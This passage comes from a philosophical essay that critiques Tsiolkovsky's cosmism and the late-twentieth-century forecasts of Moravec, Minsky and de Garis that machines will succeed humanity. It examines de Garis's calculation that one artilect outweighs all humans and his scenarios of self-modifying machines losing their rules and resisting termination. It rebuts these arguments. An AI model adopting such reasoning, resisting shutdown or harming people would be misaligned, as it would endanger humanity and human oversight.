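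Tsiolkovsky differs most from Fedorov here, since Fedorov's common task was to bring back particular people. In 1935 Tsiolkovsky wrote that the dead live on in bliss but lose all their past, so kinship has no meaning after death. According to Siddiqi, this philosophy largely explains why he showed so little sorrow when several of his children died young, two of them by suicide. Yet it troubled him that those who start wars would enjoy the same afterlife as Galileo, and he noticed that even rationalists go on praying for their dead.

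### Would more happiness justify removing the less perfect?

Some of Tsiolkovsky's reasoning holds even without his claims about atoms. Most fish and insects starve or are eaten within days of hatching. If such lives contain more pain than pleasure, preventing them would reduce suffering and wrong nobody, because the creatures would never exist.

This justification covers much less than Tsiolkovsky wanted. He constantly used "suffering" and "imperfect" interchangeably, but many simple creatures may be content. By his own account, a single-celled organism lives in complete equilibrium. A planet with only microbes would therefore contain no suffering to relieve, and visitors could justify clearing it only as a way to prevent pain that might evolve later, or because they wanted the space.

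There is also a problem with the arithmetic. Suppose that a share q of all living matter belongs to perfected beings with happiness h, and that the rest belongs to creatures that suffer to the degree s. An atom that wanders at random, and never notices the gaps between lives, can expect on average

qh − (1 − q)s.

Raising q improves this figure, as he said, but the figure is an average, although he often wrote about sums. Take three equally large creatures with happiness of 10, 10 and 4. Their average is 8, and it rises to 10 if the third one vanishes, even though that creature was enjoying its life and the others are no better off. Under an ethics that aims at the highest average, people should therefore get rid of the mildly happy.

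If total happiness is what counts, removing the third creature is a loss unless a happier one takes its place, in which case it is an improvement. Tsiolkovsky's universe has councils of planets, suns and whole galaxies, each under a president higher than the last, and he insisted that perfection has no upper limit. Every being is therefore imperfect compared with some possible successor, and could be replaced. By his reasoning, a president of the tenth rank should make way for one of the eleventh if the replacement is painless.

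To reject this, one has to say that a creature already alive has a claim to its own life and future, and that a newcomer's happiness does not make up for taking them away. One can believe that and still think a universe with more happiness is better.

### Svyatogor's rights and Vernadsky's noosphere

The Biocosmists, a small group of anarchists and poets around Alexander Svyatogor (real name Agienko), declared in 1921 and 1922 that each person has a right to exist forever and to move freely through cosmic space. They dismissed the rights of the French Revolution as imaginary by comparison. Unlike Tsiolkovsky, who called death an illusion, Svyatogor treated it as an injustice. In *Knocking on Heaven's door*, a chapter of his *Tales of the Turing Church*, Giulio Prisco quotes Svyatogor's priorities, which were immortality for the living, then space travel, then the resurrection of the dead.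 Svyatogor rejected Fedorov's religion, and he expected the Soviet state to carry out the programme.

A right to go on living protects the imperfect from removal, which Tsiolkovsky's ethics does not. That right alone would not forbid a ban on births, and people who never die would have a reason to impose one once they ran short of room. The right to space travel eases the shortage for a while. It is also unclear who must honour a right to something nobody yet knows how to provide. When Lenin died in 1924, the group announced a plan to resurrect him. It published two journals and soon broke up, and the Soviet regime later sent Svyatogor to a labour camp.

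The geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky (1863–1945) was far more sober. His book *The Biosphere* (1926) describes how living things have remade the Earth's surface and air. In the 1930s he adopted the word noosphere, coined by French colleagues from the Greek for mind, for the stage at which human thought and labour become the main force reshaping the biosphere. He meant this as a geological claim and cited mining, farming and the manufacture of new materials as evidence. He left open how thought, which is not a form of energy, can alter material processes.

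In a 1925 essay, Vernadsky imagined people making food directly from sunlight and minerals, without plants or animals, an idea close to Tsiolkovsky's sun-fed organisms. But his view did not depend on atoms having feelings, and he did not propose replacing anyone. He regarded the biological unity and equality of all human beings as a fact that the noosphere would build on. The weakness of his view is its optimism, because thought now shapes the planet but may not shape it well, as he knew from living through two world wars.

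### Was there ever a movement?

George M. Young treats these writers as a real tendency with shared themes, including immortality, the settlement of space and humanity's active part in evolution. The philosopher Boris Groys also grouped Fedorov, Tsiolkovsky and Svyatogor in his anthology *Russian Cosmism* (2018). He reads Fedorov as a theorist of biopolitics, the use of power to manage human life. Chepurin and Dubilet reject this reading because Fedorov put the dead before the living. Biopolitics is a much better description of Tsiolkovsky's breeding plans.

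Siddiqi, like Hagemeister, regards the tradition as a later construction. He finds that the term "Russian cosmism" probably first appeared in print in a 1970 encyclopedia article on Vernadsky. That year a young philologist, Nikolai Gavriushin, gave a paper on the history of Russian cosmism at the annual Tsiolkovsky conference in Kaluga. From the late 1970s Svetlana Semenova promoted Fedorov as a Russian cosmist, and in her 1993 anthology she treated "active evolution", humanity's conscious steering of its own development, as the idea that united the cosmists.

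The evidence of who read whom supports the sceptics. Vernadsky probably never heard of Fedorov, and Tsiolkovsky never used the term "cosmist". Hagemeister traces many of Tsiolkovsky's ideas about matter and consciousness to two Germans, Gustav Fechner and Ernst Haeckel. Siddiqi found no published discussion of Tsiolkovsky's philosophy in the Soviet press of the 1920s and 1930s, and no sign that the engineers who built the Soviet space programme drew on it. Only the Biocosmists and a small circle of Fedorov's followers behaved like members of a movement. Young's themes are real, but people can arrive at similar hopes separately, especially when they read the same popular science and live through the same revolution.

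People have since used the label politically. In 1998 the present-day cosmist L. V. Leskov proposed Tsiolkovsky's legacy as a basis for Russia's national revival. Tsiolkovsky himself had looked forward to a single president for all mankind, with higher presidents for the solar system and the stars.

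## Machines as humanity's successors, 1988 to 1997

Tsiolkovsky expected perfected descendants of humanity to replace present-day people. From the late 1980s, a few AI researchers predicted that these descendants would be machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky called the machines humanity's children and welcomed them. De Garis, who began to publish on the subject in 1989, was much less sure that they should be welcomed, because he doubted that anyone could make them keep caring about people.

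### Moravec's retirement plan and Minsky's new brains

Moravec ran the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) forecast that machines would equal people by 2040. He based this on the falling price of computation, which he traced back to the punch-card machines of the 1890s and extended into the future. Leithauser (1989), in *No Loyalty to DNA*, a review for *The New Yorker*, reports Moravec's estimate that a dollar bought a trillion times as much computation as it had at the start of the century, a doubling about every two years. The largest supercomputers of the time matched the one-gram brain of a mouse.

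Moravec thought such machines would end the dominance of genes. *All quotes from Hans Moravec's Mind Children*, on organism.earth, includes his argument that people inherit a culture as well as genes, and keep it in their heads, in libraries and increasingly in computers. The culture still needs people to maintain it, though machines do a little more of that work every year. Once machines can repair, reproduce and improve themselves, the culture can pass from one generation of machines to the next without people. Moravec wrote that humanity would then have been "usurped by its own artificial progeny".

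Moravec did not expect humanity's machine progeny to kill anyone on Earth. Some people would move their minds into computers, and the rest would retire. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) proposed that governments tax fully automated companies and pay everyone a pension, gradually lowering the retirement age to birth. Robots would have no vote. People who wanted to grow far beyond human limits would have to give up their vote, their pension and the right to live on Earth, in return for enough money to set up a homestead in space. Moravec called these emigrants "Exes", along with any robot companies that had lost their parent firms. But in space, an Ex that fell behind its neighbours would probably be "eaten", and its matter and useful thoughts would serve someone else's goals. He thought this might routinely happen to people who left Earth too late.

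Minsky (1994), a co-founder of MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, predicted in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* that people would replace their worn-out organs, then parts of their brains, and eventually the whole brain. He wanted this partly because human memory holds so little. Experiments suggested that nobody retains more than about 2 bits per second, so a person who studied for twelve hours a day for a hundred years would learn some three billion bits, less than a compact disc holds. An artificial brain might also think a million times faster than a natural one, so that half a minute would feel like a year. He saw no sense in asking whether machines would replace "us", because he expected people to turn themselves into the machines.

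When Minsky presented these ideas to several audiences, at least three quarters of listeners seemed to feel that human lives were already long enough. He found this worrying and wondered whether people with so little to lose might be dangerous. The answers also suggest that many people would decline the new brains, and he said little about what would happen to those who did.

### What parents accept from their children

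Minsky answered the question in his title by saying that robots will inherit the Earth, "but they will be our children". The comparison is comforting because parents expect to die first and usually hope that their children will surpass them. It also presents the future as a continuation of the present. Moravec, who once remarked that he had "no loyalty to DNA", imagined human culture continuing, and Minsky imagined the person continuing too.

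But parents can be glad that their children will outlive them without agreeing to let their children kill them. Parents will die eventually whatever their children do, but humanity has no fixed lifespan, so if machines exterminate it, they take away a future it could otherwise have had.

Human children also belong to humanity, whereas machines would displace both the farmer and the farmer's daughter. Recently the comparison has shifted toward mind children replacing biological ones. Spinney (2026), in *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?*, describes a Silicon Valley dinner at which the host told his guests, who all worked in AI, that theirs was the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically.

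Some animal parents do make way for their offspring. Minsky mentions an octopus that stops eating after it spawns and starves to death, though it lives twice as long if someone removes a certain gland. He thought evolution might favour offspring that do not have to compete with living parents. Humans and elephants are exceptions, in his account, because their young learn so much from their elders. That exception gives humanity little protection, since machines could copy everything people know and then no longer need them as teachers. In any case, an arrangement is not good just because natural selection produced it.

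People also cannot count on machines to feel what grown children usually feel for their parents, because human affection depends on a nature that parents and children share. The writer Michael Anissimov raised this point against David Brin, who hoped that people could draw AIs into a civil society whose members hold one another to account. In a reply on the Foresight Institute's website, he objected that a huge range of possible minds might not care at all, even if people invited them in.

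Moravec's retirement plan fits the comparison of machines to children best, because grown children do support their aged parents. But the machines that pay the pensions are more like contented slaves, because he wanted to keep them in "disenfranchised bondage" and build them to enjoy it. In *The Age of Robots*, a longer account of the same future, he added that companies would understand their customers' minds well enough to steer them "like adults redirecting toddlers", which puts humans in the role of the children. The Exes are the machines most like independent offspring, and Moravec thought they were too dangerous to live on Earth.

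Minsky's version avoids the killing if everyone changes willingly, but it may still end the species. That would be a real loss, though very different from a massacre. Leithauser suggested that man may make himself extinct on the day he makes himself immortal, because mortality has shaped nearly everything people hope for and most of the art they love.

### The machine that experiments on itself

De Garis made a similar forecast in his 1989 article for *AI Magazine*, predicting that computers would have as many artificial neurons as the human brain within a generation and that researchers would learn to use them in brainlike ways within two. He called for a world conference on the "artilect debate". In the paper that followed, he compared his colleagues with the physicists who learned in the 1930s that the uranium atom could be split, few of whom thought hard about nuclear war, and added that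 an atomic bomb at least has the advantage of being totally stupid.

De Garis worried that an artilect would experiment on its own structure, and he called such a machine a "Darwinian artilect". By his figures, electronic signals travel about a million times faster than nerve impulses, and an artilect could add components without any obvious limit. Each redesign would make the machine better at the next one, until artilects saw people the way people see mice.

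De Garis noticed that a machine altering itself would have trouble judging which changes are improvements. It can judge a new memory or a new sense by how well it serves the machine's goals. But any machine must have some topmost structures, and if it alters those, it has no higher standard for judging the result. Living things have survival as their standard, and he thought artilects might have to adopt it too. That would cause trouble among them, since they need never die and a failed experiment might refuse to let its "parent" artilects terminate it, so parents and offspring might have to fight over which of them lives. They could limit the number of experiments and stagnate, accept death for older versions, or migrate into space in search of resources.

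De Garis therefore did not trust built-in rules. In Isaac Asimov's stories, three laws require robots to keep people from harm, to obey them and, where those duties allow, to preserve themselves. De Garis objected that the circuits holding such laws are part of the structure that changes. People could not check the changes, because understanding them would take more than human intelligence. An artilect that had lost its sympathy for humans might then respond to a shortage of materials by removing the "hungriest" of the inferior species. He remarked that people have no qualms about killing mosquitoes or cattle. Many people do have qualms about killing cattle, so a wide gap in intelligence doesn't settle how the more intelligent side behaves, but it is hardly reassuring to depend on some artilects having similar qualms about killing humans.

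A small calculation shows how the argument works. Suppose that each change has one chance in a thousand of destroying the rule against harming people, and that nothing ever restores it. The probability that the rule survives n changes is

0.999ⁿ,

which is about 37 per cent after a thousand changes and about one in 22,000 after ten thousand. A machine that redesigns itself very quickly would get there soon.

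The weak point is the assumption that nothing protects the rule. A mother who loves her son would refuse a pill that made her indifferent to him, even if it also made her much cleverer. Similarly, an artilect that cared about people would have a reason to reject changes that might stop it caring. It could also keep a spare copy of the rule and check itself against the copy. Minsky pointed out that many computers already protect their most important programs this way. He thought animals had never evolved such a scheme because perfect error correction would stop mutation and so prevent their descendants from adapting. But an artilect could experiment freely with its memory while leaving its morals alone.

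De Garis could answer in two ways. He could say that an artilect may fail to foresee what a change to itself will do, especially if the change makes it more complex, and that a rule left intact can take on a different meaning when the rest of the mind changes. This is a good reason to fear self-modifying machines. He could also reply that a machine with permanently protected morals is not what he means by an artilect, but that only limits his argument to the kind of machine he fears.

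Moravec was more confident about rules. He wanted automated companies to carry an elaborate version of Asimov's laws, perhaps the whole of corporate law, and thought that after some tuning they would be happy to die rather than break it. If a company did go rogue, the others would suppress it together. Yet he expected the laws to matter less and less in space, where company divisions would alter themselves without direction from human voters. He hoped that decency would survive there because immortals need good reputations. His view of whether rules would survive free self-modification was therefore closer to de Garis's than his cheerfulness suggests.

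### A ban as a "crime"

In 1990 de Garis asked his readers to imagine that the world had established a ban on artilects, or at least a moratorium, and then asked whether it should last forever. Could one not argue, he wrote, that failing to use humanity's power to begin the next phase of evolution would be a "crime" on a cosmic scale? He posed this only as a question, with "crime" in quotation marks, and did not start putting a number on an artilect's worth until 2001.

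Minsky ended his essay with the related thought that people owe their minds to all the creatures that lived and died in the course of evolution, and must see that this work does not end in "meaningless waste". Fedorov also believed that the living owe a debt to the dead, but he wanted to repay it to the dead themselves. Those earlier creatures gain nothing from a superhuman machine, and they were not working towards one. Evolution has no predetermined next phase, so the duty to build artilects has to come from their value, and calling them an evolutionary step adds nothing to that value.

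Even if the "crime" is real, it is an objection only to a permanent ban. The stars will last for billions of years, so the artilects would lose almost nothing from a pause of a century or two. A Cosmist could accept a long moratorium while people looked for a safer way to build them. De Garis would probably say that no such way exists, but that is an engineering claim, which people would have time to test during a moratorium.

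He stressed the political obstacle to a ban. Only a world state could enforce it everywhere, and he thought such a state was unlikely to exist within the 20 to 50 years he had in mind. Until then, military powers would say they could not stop in case the other side built smarter "soldier robots". He suggested that the danger was a strong reason to set up a skeleton world government within a generation, and hoped that global telecommunications and an emerging world language would make this less naive than it sounded. Telecommunications did spread as he expected, but civil wars between speakers of one language show that people can talk to one another easily and still refuse to share a government.

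### A planet for the Cosmists

De Garis's other solution was to separate the two sides. Spaceships might carry whole populations of Cosmist scientists and technicians to a distant planet, where they could build their artilects and "suffer the consequences". The plan's appeal is that, apart from any children born there, only people who had accepted the risk would bear it. He doubted that it would satisfy the Terrans, because the artilects might return, and with their superior intellects they could easily overcome any defences.

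The same doubt applies to Moravec's plan to banish the Exes. He suggested that law-abiding companies could defend the Earth against threats from the solar system. But he also predicted that the space frontier, with fewer restrictions and more competition, would develop faster than Earth's tame economy. If so, the defenders would fall further and further behind.

By 1997 de Garis had come to see the departure itself as a cause of war. Finney summarized de Garis's interview with *Wired* on 28 August that year for the Extropians mailing list, whose members hoped to overcome human limits through technology. De Garis's own machines were still modest. According to an abstract on the Krasnow Institute's website, his group was building a life-sized robot kitten, Robokoneko, and planned to control it with an artificial brain of 10,000 modules.

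Finney noticed that de Garis and Moravec both expected advanced machines to develop in space while ordinary people held the Earth. Moravec expected a period of stability to follow, in which the machines would leave the Earth alone while their own skills matured. De Garis thought the Terrans would instead pursue the Cosmists into space and try to destroy them, and that the Cosmists would have to develop weapons as quickly as they could.

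In 1990 de Garis had worried about artilects returning to Earth, but in this later version the fighting can start before any artilects exist. The earlier worry helps to explain the change. If the Terrans believe that finished artilects could defeat any defence, their best chance is to attack before the artilects are finished, and Cosmists who know this have reason to hurry.

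## De Garis's argument that one artilect is worth more than humanity, 2001 to 2008

De Garis ranked the failure to build an artilect as a worse loss than human extinction because he thought a single artilect would be worth between 10²⁴ (a trillion trillion) and 10³⁶ human beings. He seems to have taken these numbers from estimates of how fast a machine could process information. The estimates are optimistic, but his inference from speed to worth is weaker, and he gives no argument for it. He has other reasons for valuing artilects, the best of which is a story about bacteria.

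### How fast an asteroid could think

De Garis begins his calculation with the human brain. In his 2008 paper he gives it about 10¹¹ neurons, each of which connects to roughly 10⁴ others, and he assumes that each connection carries at most about 10 bits a second. A brain therefore processes

10¹¹ × 10⁴ × 10 = 10¹⁶ bits a second.

For the machine, he assumes that a single atom can store one bit, with a high-energy state for a 1 and a low-energy state for a 0. A handheld object contains about 10²⁴ atoms. If each atom can switch between the two states in a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds), the object can perform 10²⁴ × 10¹⁵ = 10³⁹ switches a second, which he rounds up to 10⁴⁰. An artilect the size of an asteroid would have many more atoms and be faster still.

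| | Bits processed a second | Multiple of a human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 10¹⁶ | 1 |
| Handheld device | 10⁴⁰ | 10²⁴ |
| Asteroid (2008 paper) | 10⁵² | 10³⁶ |
| Asteroid (2001 draft) | 10⁵⁵ | 10³⁹ |

The asteroid figures differ because de Garis was not consistent about how many atoms an asteroid has. In the 2001 draft, he gives it 10⁴⁰, enough for a rock about six kilometres across. In his essay of the same year, he gives it 10³⁶ but still arrives at 10⁵⁵ switches a second, although 10³⁶ atoms switching every femtosecond would give only 10⁵¹. These slips hardly affect his argument, because the number would still be astronomically large if it were ten orders of magnitude smaller.

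The 2001 draft also expresses processing speed in human lifetimes. Eighty years is about 2.5 billion seconds, so a brain working at 10¹⁶ bits a second processes about 2.5 × 10²⁵ bits in a lifetime. At 10⁵⁵ bits a second, an asteroid would process about 4 × 10²⁹ lifetimes' worth of bits every second. De Garis rounds this to 10³⁰.

De Garis makes a similar calculation for knowledge. He assumes that humanity doubles its knowledge every ten years, and he puts the processing of ten billion brains over a decade at 10³⁵ bits. On these assumptions, an artilect could produce as much knowledge as humanity had in 2000 about 10²⁰ times a second. But knowledge doesn't come from thinking alone. To learn whether a drug prevents heart attacks over ten years, a doctor has to watch patients for ten years, however fast she thinks.

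De Garis also thought that these numbers might be far too small, because artilects would be quantum computers. A quantum computer with N bits can hold a blend of 2ᴺ states, and he took this to mean that it can test all of them at once. This is a common misunderstanding, because reading out the result yields only one of the states. Theorists have proved that for a plain search through a list of possibilities, a quantum computer can at best reduce the number of steps to about its square root, which is a large gain but far smaller than the one he had in mind.

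### One bit per atom

De Garis expected engineers to store one bit on one atom by about 2020. He got the date by extending Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two. Physicists at IBM stored a bit on a single holmium atom in 2017, but they had to keep the atom close to absolute zero and use a special microscope to read the bit.

Ordinary products store data far less densely than this. A memory card the size of a fingernail can now hold two terabytes, or about 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. The card, including its casing, contains something like 10²² atoms, or close to a billion for each bit. Closing that gap would take about thirty more doublings. At one doubling every two years, engineers would close it in the 2080s, still within the century de Garis was writing about. But memory makers now add capacity largely by stacking layers of cells instead of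 shrinking them, so nobody can count on that pace.

Heat is a bigger obstacle than storage. In the 1960s the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out that erasing a bit at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. A handheld device that erased 10⁴⁰ bits a second would give off 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, more than a hundred times the power of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

De Garis knew that ordinary circuits of this density would explode. The solution was reversible computing, which he considered one of the great discoveries of the twentieth century. Reversible circuits never erase information. An ordinary AND gate takes in two bits and puts out one, so the output does not always determine the inputs. A Fredkin gate has three inputs and three outputs and loses no information. A computer built from such gates calculates an answer, copies it, and then runs the calculation backwards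 to its starting point. De Garis concluded that such a computer would produce almost no heat and could therefore be any size. In practice, reversible circuits come close to producing no heat only when they run slowly, which is hard to combine with switching every femtosecond.

His speeds are therefore closer to an upper limit than a forecast. But an asteroid-sized computer a trillion times slower than his 2008 figure would still process far more than all human brains combined, so the question of what such a machine would be worth remains.

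### From speed to worth

In the 2001 draft, de Garis values one artilect at a trillion trillion humans. In the essay, he raises this to a trillion trillion trillion, which is also how many times more intelligent than a human he expects an artilect to be. He doesn't explain either figure, but he seems to have assumed that worth is proportional to intelligence, and intelligence to processing speed.

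De Garis half concedes that the second assumption is false. In the essay he writes that speed and size do not guarantee intelligence, though he thinks intelligence requires them. In 2008 he noted that the best supercomputers were close to a brain's 10¹⁶ bits a second but still far from intelligent. Since 2022 the fastest supercomputers have performed more than 10¹⁸ calculations a second. If speed measured worth, permanently switching off one of these machines would be at least as bad as killing a hundred people.

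Suppose, though, that an artilect turns out to be as intelligent as he hopes. Let it be worth W humans, and let N be the number of people alive. Imagine a project that would certainly kill everyone but would raise the probability of one artilect by q. If worth simply adds up, the project is worthwhile when

qW > N, or q > N/W.

If N is 10¹⁰, a little more than the present population, and W is 10²⁴, the project has to raise the probability by only 10⁻¹⁴, which is roughly the chance of correctly calling 46 coin tosses in a row. If W is 10³⁶, the required rise is only 10⁻²⁶. Even if extinction also prevented 10¹⁶ future lives, a W of 10²⁴ would still justify the project if it raised the probability by about one in a hundred million.

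De Garis wrote in the draft that he was not the "misanthropic, fanatical type of Cosmist" who could calmly sacrifice a billion people for one advanced artilect. Yet if an artilect is worth 10²⁴ humans, a billion people are worth one quadrillionth of an artilect, and refusing the trade would be absurd. He also asked himself whether he would continue his work if he knew it would lead to billions of deaths. He answered that his "cold Cosmist side" would push ahead, but that his human side found the idea totally repulsive. He described this as a conflict between head and heart, but his revulsion may instead be a sign that the calculation is wrong.

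The result depends on the assumption that worth grows in direct proportion to processing speed. If worth instead grew with the logarithm of speed, every tenfold increase would add the same amount. A human's 10¹⁶ would then count as 16 and an artilect's 10⁵² as 52. An artilect would be worth 52/16 = 3.25 humans, so saving four people would be better than building one artilect.

I would be wrong to treat this as a serious measure of worth.

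The logarithmic ratio depends on the unit, since counting bits per year instead of per second reduces it from 3.25 to about 2.5. The logarithm is only one example of another scale, but de Garis gives no reason to prefer his own scale, and the choice between the two changes an artilect's worth by a factor of more than 10³⁵.

De Garis calculates that a machine with human intelligence and electronic speed could finish a four-year doctorate in about 30 seconds, but it would still have earned only one doctorate. People don't value one another in proportion to how fast they think, and nobody would give a physicist two seats in a lifeboat for thinking twice as fast as the other passengers.

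A Cosmist can best defend direct proportion by counting minds. Many people accept that two good lives are worth twice as much as one, and a large enough computer could hold many minds. De Garis estimates that an asteroid could simulate 10¹⁸ human brains, allowing a trillion bits for each neuron. The speed of light also makes many minds more likely than a single one. Light takes about 20 microseconds to cross six kilometres, and in that time every atom would switch 20 billion times, so distant parts of the asteroid would have to do most of their thinking separately.

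If each of those 10¹⁸ minds had a life as good as a human one, the asteroid would be worth 10¹⁸ humans by an ordinary headcount. This is a much better argument than the one from speed, but it supports creating a very large population and doesn't depend on godlike intelligence. It also won't persuade anyone who thinks that people who never exist lose nothing. Those who accept it could still fill an asteroid with happy minds without exterminating the people on Earth.

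### The big picture

De Garis considers the "big picture" his strongest argument. Humans live for about 80 years in a universe billions of years old with a trillion trillion stars, and he finds their daily concerns petty by comparison. An artilect could live forever, travel among the stars and discover laws of nature that no human could understand. He thinks people could become part of something that matters on the scale of the universe by building one.

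The philosopher Guy Kahane (2013), in *Our Cosmic Insignificance*, argues that the size of the universe does not affect the value of what is in it. Pain, for example, is just as bad in a vast universe as in a tiny one. Danaher (2013), in *Are we cosmically insignificant?*, agrees that a large universe does not make things that are valuable in themselves less valuable.

But Kahane thinks people who feel insignificant are not simply confused, because significance is different from value. He takes a thing's significance to be the attention it deserves, given everything else of value. A stain on a suit is a small misfortune, but it deserves no attention from someone who has just witnessed a tragedy. Only other things of value can make humanity insignificant in this way, and nearly all of the universe is empty space and lifeless matter. If there is no life elsewhere, life on Earth may be the only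 thing of value, which would make humans immensely significant. They would be much less significant if the universe were full of other civilisations.

This causes trouble for de Garis, who thinks it almost certain that a "zillion" biological civilisations have arisen elsewhere and gone on to build artilects. If so, failing to build one more would hardly be a cosmic tragedy. But if humans are alone, their survival matters more in the big picture.

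Kahane adds that a perfect God would threaten human significance far more than empty space does. Artilects might have the same effect once they existed. Human insignificance would then be a result of building them, so it can't be the reason to build them.

The best Cosmist reply starts from what Kahane accepts, not from size. He thinks human intelligence brings a special kind of value, and he grants that beings as good as humans, "or much better", could have evolved instead. A Cosmist can argue that if intelligence makes a human life more valuable than a mouse's, greater intelligence could make a life even more valuable, and that an empty universe is a good reason to create such lives.

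This is a reasonable argument that artilects could be worth more than people, but it doesn't show how much more. It also gives Cosmists a reason to be careful, because if humans are the only intelligent beings in the universe, a failed attempt to build artilects that killed everyone might leave nobody to try again.

### A scientist's religion

De Garis dismisses traditional religions as prescientific superstition but shares the longing he thinks produced them. In the 2001 draft, he explains that this longing grew stronger in his fifties, as his friends began to die. His second wife had died of lung cancer about a year earlier. He wanted something awe-inspiring that he could believe in as a scientist, and he writes that he was deeply moved the day he first thought of Cosmism as a religion.

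The artilect would be cosmism's god. It might surround a star and absorb all its energy, turn one chemical element into another inside its own body, or even create new universes and watch them develop. Unlike the gods of other religions, it would be something people could build. De Garis compares it to the pyramids, which he thinks the pharaohs built to leave a mark after they died.

This helps explain why someone would devote a career to artilects, but it is poor evidence that artilects would be good. Volcanoes and nuclear explosions also inspire awe. Religious people usually worship a god for its goodness as well as its power, but de Garis insists that nobody can predict how an artilect would treat people. The comfort and sense of purpose he hopes for would also benefit living humans, and would end if the artilects killed everyone.

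### The alien and the bacteria

De Garis imagines an alien with godlike technology visiting the Earth three billion years ago, when all life is single-celled. The alien changes the DNA of every bacterium so that none can ever evolve into a larger creature. There will never be plants, animals or people, and nobody will write Beethoven's Ninth Symphony. De Garis asks whether that is a tragedy. This argument does not rely on large numbers or religious feeling.

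De Garis then points out that larger creatures later ate bacteria in enormous numbers. People accept this as necessary for everything that followed. If artilects wipe out billions of humans, he suggests, they may then create their own equivalent of Beethoven's Ninth, which humans could no more appreciate than a mouse could study general relativity.

Many readers will feel that the alien has done something terrible, even though the people it prevented from existing never miss their lives. This supports the idea of impersonal value, which the strongest form of Cosmism requires. The story is less useful for judging human extinction, because bacteria, as far as anyone knows, feel nothing and have no plans or families. Bacteria also survived and still vastly outnumber every larger form of life, and many live inside animals, so the closest parallel would be a future in which both artilects and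 people flourish.

The alien also sabotages a process already under way, whereas people who decide against building artilects only decline to start one. In a fairer version of the story, the alien would find a planet of villagers and learn that a more brilliant species will evolve there only if the villagers die out. Few people would want the alien to kill the villagers or call it a tragedy if the alien left them alone.

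De Garis's remark that humans are too limited to appreciate what artilects create also weakens his argument. If nobody can judge those creations, he can't know that they would be worth billions of lives. A Cosmist might reply that a child who can't read may still be right to believe that novels are worth reading. But the child can trust adults who have read them, and nobody has such testimony about artilects.

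### Would anyone hear the symphony?

Beethoven's Ninth is valuable largely because people hear it. Even Beethoven, who was deaf when he finished it, could hear it in his imagination. An artilect that processed information without experiencing anything could write a symphony but would never hear one.

Kahane quotes the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that a universe without any mind would contain nothing good in itself. He also discusses G. E. Moore, who at first gave unobserved beauty only negligible value of its own. On either view, if artilects without experience exterminated humanity and nobody else was there to enjoy their work, almost nothing of value would remain, regardless of the artilects' speed.

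De Garis expects artilects to be conscious. He argues that nature already builds conscious beings out of ordinary molecules, since a pregnant woman's food becomes part of her baby, and that science will eventually learn to do the same. This is a good reason to think that a machine could be conscious if it copied the brain closely enough. But he also expects engineers to stop copying the brain once they have a general theory of intelligence. His own method, evolvable hardware, selects circuits by how well they perform a task, so it would not favor a conscious circuit over an unconscious one that performed equally well.

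De Garis seems to think that awareness matters morally. One correspondent proposed putting an artilect in front of a mirror and destroying it if it recognised itself. De Garis replied that many Cosmists would regard this as murder, and he accused the correspondent of not recognising "silicon rights". Yet his valuation would give a conscious machine and an unconscious one the same worth if they ran at the same speed.

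A Cosmist could answer that an artilect's potential worth outweighs the doubt about whether it would be conscious. If an artilect has only a one per cent chance of being conscious, and would be worth 10²⁴ humans if it were, its expected worth is still 10²² humans. The arithmetic is correct, but even a one-in-a-billion chance would give an expected worth of 10¹⁵ humans. Anyone who reasons this way has to accept that practically no amount of doubt about artilects could count against building them.

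### Striving and destiny

De Garis's remaining argument about human nature is that people are born to strive. He thinks evolution favoured curious apes and humans because they learned about their surroundings faster, and that their descendants will build artilects for the same reason that Edmund Hillary climbed Everest. He adds that once the whole world is rich, people will become bored and need a great new goal. In 2008 de Garis described building artilects as inevitable and wrote that Cosmists see it as humanity's destiny to be the stepping stone to a higher form of being. (He also lists economic and military momentum, but these are reasons to expect artilects, not reasons to want them.)

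De Garis's own example of curiosity shows why his argument doesn't extend to extinction. He writes that somebody had to be the first to discover that arsenic is poisonous, and the neighbours learned from that person's death. Curiosity helped the group because the neighbours were still alive, but if artilects kill everyone, nobody will be left to learn from the mistake.

Evolution also gave people a fear of death and a wish to protect their children, and de Garis expects these feelings to drive the Terrans. Human nature therefore gives people motives both for and against building artilects. De Garis remarks elsewhere in the draft that "can does not imply ought", meaning that people should not build artilects merely because they are able to. An urge to build them is not a sufficient reason either.

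The biologist T. H. Huxley made the general point in *Evolution and Ethics*, an 1893 lecture. He called the struggle for existence the "cosmic process" and denied that it had any relation to moral ends. He thought societies make moral progress by combating this process, not by imitating it or running away from it. As Lander University explains in a summary of the lecture, "survival of the fittest" only means adaptation to current conditions. Antibiotic-resistant bacteria are fitter in a hospital, but they are not morally better. By the same reasoning, artilects could replace humans as the dominant species without the change being an improvement.

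Some of Huxley's contemporaries thought he had separated morality too sharply from nature. The Spectator replied that evolution had produced moral laws just as it had the falcon's beak and the wolf's teeth. The philosopher John Dewey, in an 1898 article also called *Evolution and Ethics*, pointed out that Huxley himself did not keep strictly to the opposition between morality and nature. The critic Leslie Stephen, in *Ethics and the Struggle for Existence*, feared that humanity might lose if it fought the cosmic process.

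Stephen's worry resembles de Garis's claim that nobody can stop the artilects. But people can have good reason to continue a struggle they expect to lose, as doctors do with death.

Cosmists can draw a better reply from the Spectator's objection. If evolution produced conscience, later stages might produce minds with a better conscience than humans have. Huxley also wanted people to subdue nature to their higher ends, and a Cosmist could say that designing a wiser successor would do this.

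This reply makes the case for artilects depend on whether they would be good, which is a much better question than whether they are humanity's destiny. But de Garis can't promise they will be good. He plans to build them by making circuits compete and discarding the losers, which is close to what Huxley meant by the cosmic process. He also believes nobody will be able to predict how the winners behave.

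## The forecast of a war that kills billions, and how it has held up

De Garis expected the quarrel over artilects to end in a war late in the twenty-first century that would kill billions of people, a toll he called gigadeath. By December 2026, some of the early steps in his forecast, such as arson and attacks on people connected with AI, had happened decades sooner than he expected. But the two armed camps had not formed, and he based his estimate of the death toll on a graph with three points.

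### From household robots to an asteroid colony

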